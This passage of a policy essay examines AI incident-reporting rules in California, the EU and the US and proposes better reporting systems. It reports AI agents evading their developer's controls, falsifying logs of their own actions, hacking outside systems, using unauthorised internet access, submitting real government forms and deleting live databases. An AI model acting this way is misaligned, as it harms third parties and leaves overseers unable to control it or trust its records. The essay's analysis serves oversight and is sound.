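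| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known harm on the required scale | No |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| "Deceptive techniques" against the developer that show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents got around OpenAI's controls and falsified some records of their own actions | Arguable |

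The attack came closest to meeting the second part. It resembled the dangerous conduct the law lists, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the known harm fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that make a risk catastrophic, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

The fourth part requires no injury, but it excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of a practice target, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. A lawyer could still argue that the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's scorer, not OpenAI's staff. Even if the scorer counts as monitoring, the deception must also have made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)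 argues that a developer cannot judge this with confidence. LawAI also notes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the prototype behind most of the attack used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. That is the most likely reading of the threshold's first three parts, and the fourth is vague enough that a company could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

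### How the requirement of harm entered the law

An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. In a 2025 press release on the California State Senate website, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Late amendments restricted some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted law defines incidents in two ways. Its chapter on employee protections includes theft of a model's weights if it damages property, but companies must report such theft only if somebody is hurt.

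Whether an escaped agent injures anyone depends partly on what it happens to reach. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network has failed in the same way whether or not a patient's treatment is interrupted. If one escape in 200 injured somebody, a rule that required companies to report only injuries would miss the other 199, which would contain most of the evidence about how agents get out. The state also couldn't calculate the share of escapes that lead to injury, because it would see only the harmful ones. American medical-device rules avoid this problem by also covering some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

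### OpenAI's request and other proposed amendments

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data.

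With the word "could", the definition would not require anyone to have been hurt, so it would cover the Hugging Face attack and most of Anthropic's test break-ins. It would leave out what OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI, such as taking administrator control of a research cluster. It would probably also leave out another Anthropic incident that Hoefer describes. When a practice copy of a US government form failed to load, the model that was supposed to fill it in found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Anthropic eventually counted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

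OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who thinks smaller competitors may struggle to afford the safeguards OpenAI now wants the law to require. His concern is a reason to examine the proposal's details, though its trigger would still be wider than the current one.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials to recommend, by 16 November, how to widen the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include more incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations would become law only if the legislature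 passed a bill, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a successor would probably decide whether to sign it.

LawAI has proposed more specific amendments that would require developers to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm followed. They would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing power went into each. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

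### The EU's two duties

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European AI Office, though it is doubtful that the text of the AI Act itself required this. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks the attack could only count as harm to property, and "property" appears to mean physical objects.

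The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable incidents, though the guidelines do not bind the courts. The code of practice has a similar provision and gives signatories five days to report such a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has declined, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

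It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that are not on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype responsible for most of the attack. It released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident within the Act. If the agents had run only on the prototype, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack.

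OpenAI does not appear to have reported everything. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, perhaps because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

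When a company does report, the European record should be much more detailed than California's. The code calls for the chain of events, an analysis of root causes, any patterns the company has noticed and the corrective measures it has taken. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Officials, at least, could use these reports to support claims about the sequence and causes of an incident. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation, notes that nobody has to investigate the company's account independently or share its lessons with other developers.

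Reports filed under Article 73 will probably give researchers little evidence about agents. The article covers the same four kinds of serious harm, but only for high-risk systems, and a coding agent that deletes a database is not usually one. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the reporting duty on general-purpose models. The consultation on that draft closed on 7 November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reported that companies had criticised the definition of a serious incident for its vague terms.

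The start date is also uncertain. RSM, an accounting firm, had expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, in most cases until as late as December 2027. A delay would leave Article 73 with little to apply to in the meantime.

### The White House accord and federal guidance

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The accord sets deadlines for bringing in outside auditors but none for reporting incidents. An auditor might discover that a company keeps poor records of its agents' failures, but the terms of the audit would determine whether anyone else learned of it.

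The White House's AI task force went further in October, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process. The statement does not appear to carry its own penalty.

In the same month, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company, so the definition covers the Hugging Face attack and probably the visa applications. It excludes cases that an attacker mainly caused, for example by planting instructions for the agent to read. The agencies also define near misses and ask companies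 to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes.

This is much closer to what safety researchers need than SB 53's definition, but companies can ignore it. California could in principle change that, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chose the substitute would break California law if it failed to follow it. It is unclear whether voluntary channels for sharing information would qualify.

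### Deleted databases and cloud outages

The rules cover even fewer of the ordinary failures that agent users complain about. When Cursor deleted PocketOS's customer database, nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there was no sign that the agent had deceived Anthropic, whose model it was using. SB 53 therefore did not apply, and neither would New York's law. The deletion would probably not count as a serious incident in the EU either, because the data was not physical property and the agent was not a high-risk system.

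If such a database held personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might apply instead. The GDPR treats accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, and the business responsible for the data must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours unless the people concerned are unlikely to be at risk. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, this duty applies in addition to the AI Act's. American state data breach laws mostly cover someone obtaining personal information without permission, so they usually don't apply to a simple deletion.

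A cloud outage like the one involving Amazon's Kiro agent would also fall outside SB 53 unless it caused catastrophic harm. Under the AI Act, a failed spending dashboard is not a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But if an outage seriously affected European customers, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, could require the cloud provider to warn the authorities within 24 hours and later explain the likely root cause.

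These older duties fall on the organisation that holds the data or runs the service, and that organisation may know little about the model. A privacy regulator mainly wants to know whose data was affected and what the business is doing about it. The business can answer fully without explaining why an agent deleted the data, and the model's developer may never hear of the event.

The law usually doesn't require a company to report that an agent deleted the company's own designs, invented test results or deliberately did poor work. Nor does it usually require a report when an agent nearly wipes a live system before an engineer stops it.

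### What researchers will be able to see

California's incident report form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A report with this information is enough to support a claim that an event occurred, but the law does not require logs, a detailed timeline, a cause or the number of runs. Companies may amend a report when they learn more, but they do not have to. If Anthropic had filed its July explanation of its test break-ins under this law, the reporting provisions would not have required it to replace that explanation in September.

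Researchers cannot request the reports, so they will have to rely on an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information", which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office does not have to review them.

The first summary could list few or no incidents, even after a year in which agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. A count of zero would mostly reflect the definition of an incident. The capture rate in the earlier formula for recorded incidents is close to zero for escapes that injure nobody, so the count would stay low even if such escapes became ten times as common. Because there are few large developers, the office may also have to remove many details to avoid identifying a company.

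The reports companies send to the AI Office are also confidential, though LawAI notes that the AI Act lets European officials share some information with American regulators. That could help governments compare accounts of the same incident, but outside researchers would still depend on what the company chose to publish.

### The case for narrow triggers

Lawmakers had reasons for requiring so little. In SB 53's preamble, they say they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and each added category gives staff more events to find, assess and describe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that compulsory transparency is the right starting point. A detailed list of reportable events could become outdated for the same reason.

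The burden would depend heavily on who had to report. If every business had to report every agent error, a regulator could receive millions of trivial reports, as the FDA did with medical devices. A rule limited to serious losses of control at large developers would produce far fewer. California attributes 80 or more losses of control to OpenAI, and even if several developers each reported that many in a year, a small team could read the reports.

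The need for secrecy is a weaker argument for narrow reporting triggers. The legislature warned that publishing reports could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident." That risk is a good reason to keep some details confidential, as SB 53 already does, but not to let companies leave incidents unreported to the state.

Legal exposure is a more serious concern. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help prosecutors as much as safety researchers. Exempting reports from records requests does not by itself stop the state from using them in court, and California has already sued OpenAI partly on the basis of the company's own disclosures. A broader reporting requirement would therefore produce more reports but might make each one less frank.

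California's purpose in passing SB 53 supports a wider reporting trigger than the current one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law was meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers could respond neither too early nor too late. But the law usually requires a report only after death or injury, so for the most dangerous kinds of failure, lawmakers get the evidence only after the harm it was supposed to help prevent.

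## Reporting rules that would produce trustworthy data

Widening the trigger in California's law would not be enough to produce reliable evidence, because companies could still file a misleading account or delete the logs needed to correct it. A reporting system that researchers could trust needs several parts, each addressing a weakness the others don't.

| Part | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
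| Triggers based on what the agent did as well as on harm | Escapes and deletions that injure nobody go unreported |
| Preserved logs | Nobody can check the order of events |
| A quick factual notice, then a full report by a fixed date | Early explanations are often wrong, and companies need not correct them |
| A confidential channel for near misses | Staff know of warning signs that never leave the company |
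| Figures on use | A count of incidents gives no rate |
| Outside investigation of serious cases | The company chooses which evidence and causes to publish |
| Public release of de-identified data | Researchers cannot see the reports that governments hold |

### Which events to report

The rule could list actions that staff can recognise without first judging how dangerous they were. A company would have to report when an agent:

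- entered a system or used an account without authorisation
- got around or switched off a control or a monitor
- destroyed or altered live data, or stopped a live service, when nobody had asked it to
- falsified records of its own actions

A separate trigger would cover deaths, injuries and large losses, because an agent can cause them while doing exactly what somebody asked.

Under these triggers, OpenAI would have had to file a report in late May 2026, when staff saw an agent using internet access that the company had not allowed. That was about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An official could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem, though a report might not have prevented the attack.

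GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses too, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Reporting every near miss would be impractical. A workable rule would require a report only if nothing but luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented an event on the list. Other near misses would go to the confidential channel.

Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. When this happens, each organisation involved should file its own report under a shared incident number, so that investigators can compare them.

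A case from October 2026 shows the value of having two accounts of the same incident. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents looked for nonexistent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they got back to the live one twice. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, although no law required it.

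### Keeping the logs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete records of what goes into and comes out of an agent, including the software around the model, and keep them longer if an investigation needs them. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic deleted most business customers' data after 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of data storage entirely.

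The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, which the company discovered about seven months later.

Keeping records longer costs money and exposes more of users' private data, so the retention period could depend on what an agent can do. It might be a year for agents that can change live systems and much less for those that only read public web pages. Once a reportable event occurs, the company should have to preserve all related records.

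The agent must not be able to edit its own log, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records. A common protection is to give each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if an entry is later changed, it no longer matches the code in the next one. The company should also keep a copy where the agent cannot reach it. These measures reveal later editing, but they cannot show that an entry was false when the agent wrote it.

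### A first notice and a full report

Companies should have to send the first notice within about 72 hours of having good reason to think that a reportable event has occurred. The notice would state what happened, when, which systems were affected, whether the danger continues and whom the company has warned, but not the cause. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly proposed coordinating the response to major incidents first and investigating root causes afterwards.

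The full report would be due 60 days after the notice, even if the company had learned nothing new, and would list every correction to the earlier account. Anthropic took 41 days to withdraw its July explanation of its test break-ins, so 60 days would have been enough. A fixed date also makes the company review the facts again. Cruise's lawyers avoided a proper review when they told the road-safety regulator that they had no updates. If the cause is still unknown after 60 days, the company should say so and set a date for the next report.

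### What a full report should contain

Ezell and colleagues say a company's incident report should include the exact model version, technical settings, a redacted log and basic information about the agent's tools. They say the company should keep for investigators the complete logs and records of recent changes to the model and of each tool's state before, during and after the incident.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* combines the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on agents that attackers have compromised. It proposes that companies record what the agent could have done as well as what it did: the tools it had and the tools it used, and its independence by design and in practice. The report would also name the account whose permissions the agent was using and trace the task to the person or agent that assigned it. The paper's two editors think the same description could also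 be useful for cases like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

In the December 2025 AWS outage, for example, these details would have shown whether Amazon's Kiro agent asked for authorisation before it acted.

The report should set out rival explanations instead of a single cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model has bad aims, and that closer study has mostly found benign explanations. In the 2025 case where a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to find out.

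An invented travel company might file this report after an agent deleted its bookings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and effects | At 14:06 on 3 March an agent deleted a live database of 41,000 bookings. The website was down for three hours. Staff restored all but 118 bookings. |
| Model version | Model M, version 4.2.1, in coding software version 0.9 |
| Instructions | "Clear out whatever old data is slowing the search page." The standing instructions did not mention live data. |
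| Tools | Available: command line, database tool, cloud controls. Used: database tool. |
| Permissions | The agent used an engineer's account, which could delete any database. The task required access to the test database only. |
| Approvals | By design, a person approves each deletion. The engineer had switched this off at 13:40. |
| Action log | 14:02, listed the databases. 14:04, read recent rows in "bookings_old". 14:06, deleted it. Full log preserved. |
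| Detection | A customer complained at 14:19. No monitor raised an alert. |
| Explanation A | The agent took "old" in the name to mean that the data was disposable. For: its reasoning mentions the name. Against: it had just read bookings made that day. Test: rename the database and rerun from 14:04. |
| Explanation B | The agent recognised live data but treated the instruction as permission. For: the instruction was broad. Against: its reasoning never calls the data live. Test: label the database "live" and rerun. |
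| Explanation C | The tool deleted the wrong database. Ruled out: the command and the deletion match. |
| Use | 52,000 agent runs in the previous 90 days, of which 1,900 had permission to delete live data. One such deletion and three known near misses. |
| Corrections | The first notice said that staff had recovered every booking. |

This report would be good evidence that the deletion happened and, if the log is authentic, good evidence of the order of events. It would also show that the broad permissions and the missing approval made the deletion possible. It would not explain why the agent chose to delete the database, but another researcher could run the proposed tests.

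### Near misses and figures on use

The confidential channel would work much like NASA's and accept reports from engineers, contractors and customers. Its analysts might have to wait for similar reports from several companies before publishing, or describe only the general hazard, to avoid identifying a developer. The law would also have to forbid retaliation and override any confidentiality agreement that prevented staff from using the channel.

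According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute found the details of how they use it unclear. Because the agreement is between companies, it does not obviously help an engineer whose employer prefers to stay silent.

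Companies should also report every quarter how much people used their agents, even if they had no incidents. They should break down the number of runs by model version, permissions and whether a person had to approve actions, because a total can hide a much higher rate among the runs where an incident was possible. In the specimen report, there was one deletion in 52,000 runs, but agents had the opportunity to delete anything in only 1,900 of them, so the rate among those was 27 times as high. If the exact numbers are commercially sensitive, the body that receives them could publish ranges.

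### Estimating what is missing

Even under good rules, incidents that nobody notices will go unreported. Auditors can estimate how many there are by comparing two separately compiled lists of incidents, a method ecologists and epidemiologists use to estimate numbers of animals and cases of disease.

Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year. Without seeing its list, auditors search its logs, its customers' complaints and the records of other affected organisations, and find 50. Ten incidents appear on both lists, so the company had reported 10 of the auditors' 50, or 20%. If it was just as likely to report the incidents that the auditors missed, its 40 reports are also about 20% of the total:

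total ≈ 40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different incidents (40 + 50 − 10), which leaves about 120 of the estimated 200 that nobody has found. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have made the overlap 7 or 13 instead of 10, which would have changed the estimated total to 286 or 154.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is seldom true. A wiped database is easy for both the company and the auditors to find, while a few wrongly merged customer accounts are hard for both. Easily found incidents therefore inflate the overlap, which makes the company look more thorough than it is and makes the estimated total too low.

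The following invented figures show how large the error can be:

| | Easily seen | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| On the company's list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On the auditors' list | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| On both lists | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The lists are independent within each group, and their combined totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 200. But there were really 350 incidents, and the company reported only 11% of them.

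Auditors can correct this by making a separate estimate for each group. That gives 20 × 20 / 8 = 50 easily seen incidents and 20 × 30 / 2 = 300 subtle ones. But the second estimate depends on just two shared incidents, and would have doubled to 600 if the auditors had found only one.

The estimated total will be too high if auditors fail to recognise that two records describe the same event, or if they search mainly in products that the company's staff ignored, because both mistakes shrink the overlap between the two sets of records. Comparing the records also cannot reveal incidents that leave no trace. Auditors could test their search by planting harmless fake incidents in the logs and counting how many they find.

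### Who should investigate serious cases

METR has made the most detailed proposal for finding root causes. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, it published a list of questions that an outside investigation should answer, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training and check whether the company's planned remedy dealt with it.

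A full inquiry would require investigators to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also have a model retrained without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

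METR wants companies to arrange such inquiries, but a company can refuse or restrict access, as OpenAI did when it cut off access to the prototype. GovAI would make independent investigation compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal investigative agency. Later that month, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called on the government to examine systemic failures and use the findings to write regulation. A government inquiry could cover the company's own decisions, which OpenAI's agreement with METR largely excluded.

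Members of both parties in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board in November, after that month's outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The United States has had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. It reviewed major hacks but could not compel anyone to give evidence. One review concerned a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. That September, Microsoft published a post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained a crucial key. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

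Outside questioning can therefore get a false explanation corrected even without a subpoena, though perhaps slowly. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during another investigation. A new board would be more secure if a statute created it, gave it subpoena powers and protected its members from dismissal. It should also be able to make a company keep the model involved available for testing, even after withdrawing it from other uses.

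### Legal protection and accountability

The main argument for legal protection is that companies will be less candid if prosecutors can use their reports against them, as California did with OpenAI's publications. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 think-tank proposal, would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme but penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI wants governments to pilot this kind of protection, known as a safe harbour.

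However, people whose data an agent destroys may need to sue for compensation, and companies that never pay for failures have less reason to prevent them. A broad safe harbour could also let a company put its most damaging facts into a report so that nobody could use them against it.

The best compromise is to bar courts from using a company's analysis of causes as evidence of liability, much as American courts generally cannot use the NTSB's findings. Victims could still obtain the underlying logs and sue over the damage. A company that filed late or left out something important would lose the protection and pay a penalty.

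The earlier decision rule shows how these measures work together. In the original example, the company should disclose an event if the chance of it emerging anyway is above 50%. Suppose protection lowers the cost of disclosure from 10 to 7, but only for companies that report, and the penalty for concealment rises from 6 to 20. With the benefit still at 2, the threshold falls to (7 − 2)/(10 + 20), or about 17%. The company would still hide an event with a 2% chance of emerging, so audits would have to raise that chance.

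Pustozerova and colleagues cite an EU aviation regulation as evidence that reporting can be mandatory without punishing the people who report. The regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reports and requires authorities to remove identifying details. But it is weaker evidence about protecting companies, because aviation's protections mainly help individual workers.

### Publicity, security and privacy

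Detailed reports risk exposing unrepaired flaws and private data. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that somebody could also attack a company's agent to force the company to report confidential information. They warn that a rival could submit false reports and compare them with the published totals to work out details of a real report.

The body that stores the reports would be a target for attackers. METR says it had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public AI models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a national archive of methods agents have used to escape would attract more determined attackers.

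The case for publicity is that outsiders often find what officials and companies miss, and secret reports would give them nothing to check. Different levels of access could meet most of both sides' concerns:

- **Investigators** would see complete records.
- **Approved researchers** would work with redacted logs on secure computers that they could not copy from.
- **The public** would get a table of incidents in broad categories.

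Pustozerova and colleagues recommend making public categories broad enough that each contains several incidents, and leaving narratives out of standard reports. This protects privacy, but it would remove the sequence of events, which safety researchers need most. Narratives should therefore remain available to approved researchers.

Removing names also makes little sense in the most serious cases, because readers would soon guess the developer. The public version should name the companies in those cases, as accident reports do, and keep anonymity for near misses. It should also state whether any removed material was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes such a statement about four developers, so companies can evidently accept the practice.

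### Broad triggers and overload

The simplest way to avoid a flood of trivial reports is to regulate only the few developers of the most advanced models.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make the strongest argument against that limit. They note that in June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm (a program that spreads between computers) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face attack. People had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, as they point out, so rules for a few developers would miss most of the places where agents can fail.

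Both concerns are reasonable, and varying the length of the report could address them. An ordinary business would fill in a form of perhaps ten boxes when an agent destroyed live data or entered someone else's system. Only large developers, and businesses with serious incidents, would write a full report. A company could combine repeated minor failures in one summary as long as the public could see it, unlike the medical-device summaries that the FDA kept hidden.

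Officials could read a random sample of the short forms instead of all of them. Suppose 100,000 arrive in a year and 1% contain signs of something serious that the sender missed. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 20 of these, from which officials could estimate that there are roughly 1,000 in total. AI models could help find the others, but MIT's pilot gives reason for caution because even its two human experts agreed poorly on severity. The form should therefore ask for facts, such as whether data was lost, and leave severity scores to later analysis.

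### A regulator or a neutral host

A regulator can demand reports, fine companies that do not send them, and order repairs. Ezell and colleagues note that governments can also require the information needed to find causes. The host of a voluntary reporting system has none of these powers and may depend on the companies for access or money.

Supporters of a neutral host reply that people are more candid with someone who cannot punish them. A 2024 report from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, favours independent outside bodies, though these could include government agencies as well as professional associations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) for getting timely, usable information to the right people, and suggests that several channels may reinforce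 one another.

Neely argues that voluntary reports already work better than regulation. In Neely's view, both organisations in the Trajectory case stayed honest because each was certain that the other would publish. Neely compares this with the nineteenth century, when insurers paid for inspections of ships long before governments regulated them. But this pressure works only if the victim knows about the incident, and the first two victims Anthropic reached did not.

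Dividing the work among three bodies makes sense. A regulator would receive the compulsory reports and impose penalties, a separate host would run the confidential channel and publish the data, and the investigation board would handle the few most serious cases. The host could pass anonymised warnings to the regulator but not the identity of anyone who reported a near miss. Three bodies would cost more than one and could fail to match their records of the same incident, which is another reason for shared incident numbers.

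The host would also need independent funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so private donors can pay for expertise on a useful scale. For a permanent host, it would be safer to use public money or a levy on developers that they could not withdraw after an embarrassing finding.

### What other industries have tried

Several parts of this system have already been used in other fields. Medical-device makers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, and NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports for 50 years. Accident investigators use subpoenas, and hospital audits have measured how much staff reports miss. Waymo's mileage figures made it possible to compare driverless cars with human drivers. These examples are better evidence that the methods produce useful information than that they prevent accidents, because prevention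 depends on how people use the information.

Other parts are largely untested:

- Nobody knows whether a safe harbour would make AI developers more candid or merely less careful.
- Comparing two lists is an established way to count animals or patients, but it may perform badly for agent incidents if both lists miss the same subtle failures.
- Pustozerova and colleagues describe recording an agent's full activity efficiently and tamper-resistantly as an unsolved research problem.
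- Rerunning an agent can help identify a cause, as Anthropic found, but investigators have little experience of doing this to a standard that a regulator could rely on.

The list of report fields also comes from expert opinion, not from trials. A regulator could test the list before passing any law by asking a few developers to complete the form for incidents they have already investigated. Two teams at each company would complete it independently, using the same logs, and officials would compare their answers. Fields on which the teams often disagreed would need clearer definitions. If a team could not fill in a field, the company would know which records it had failed to keep.
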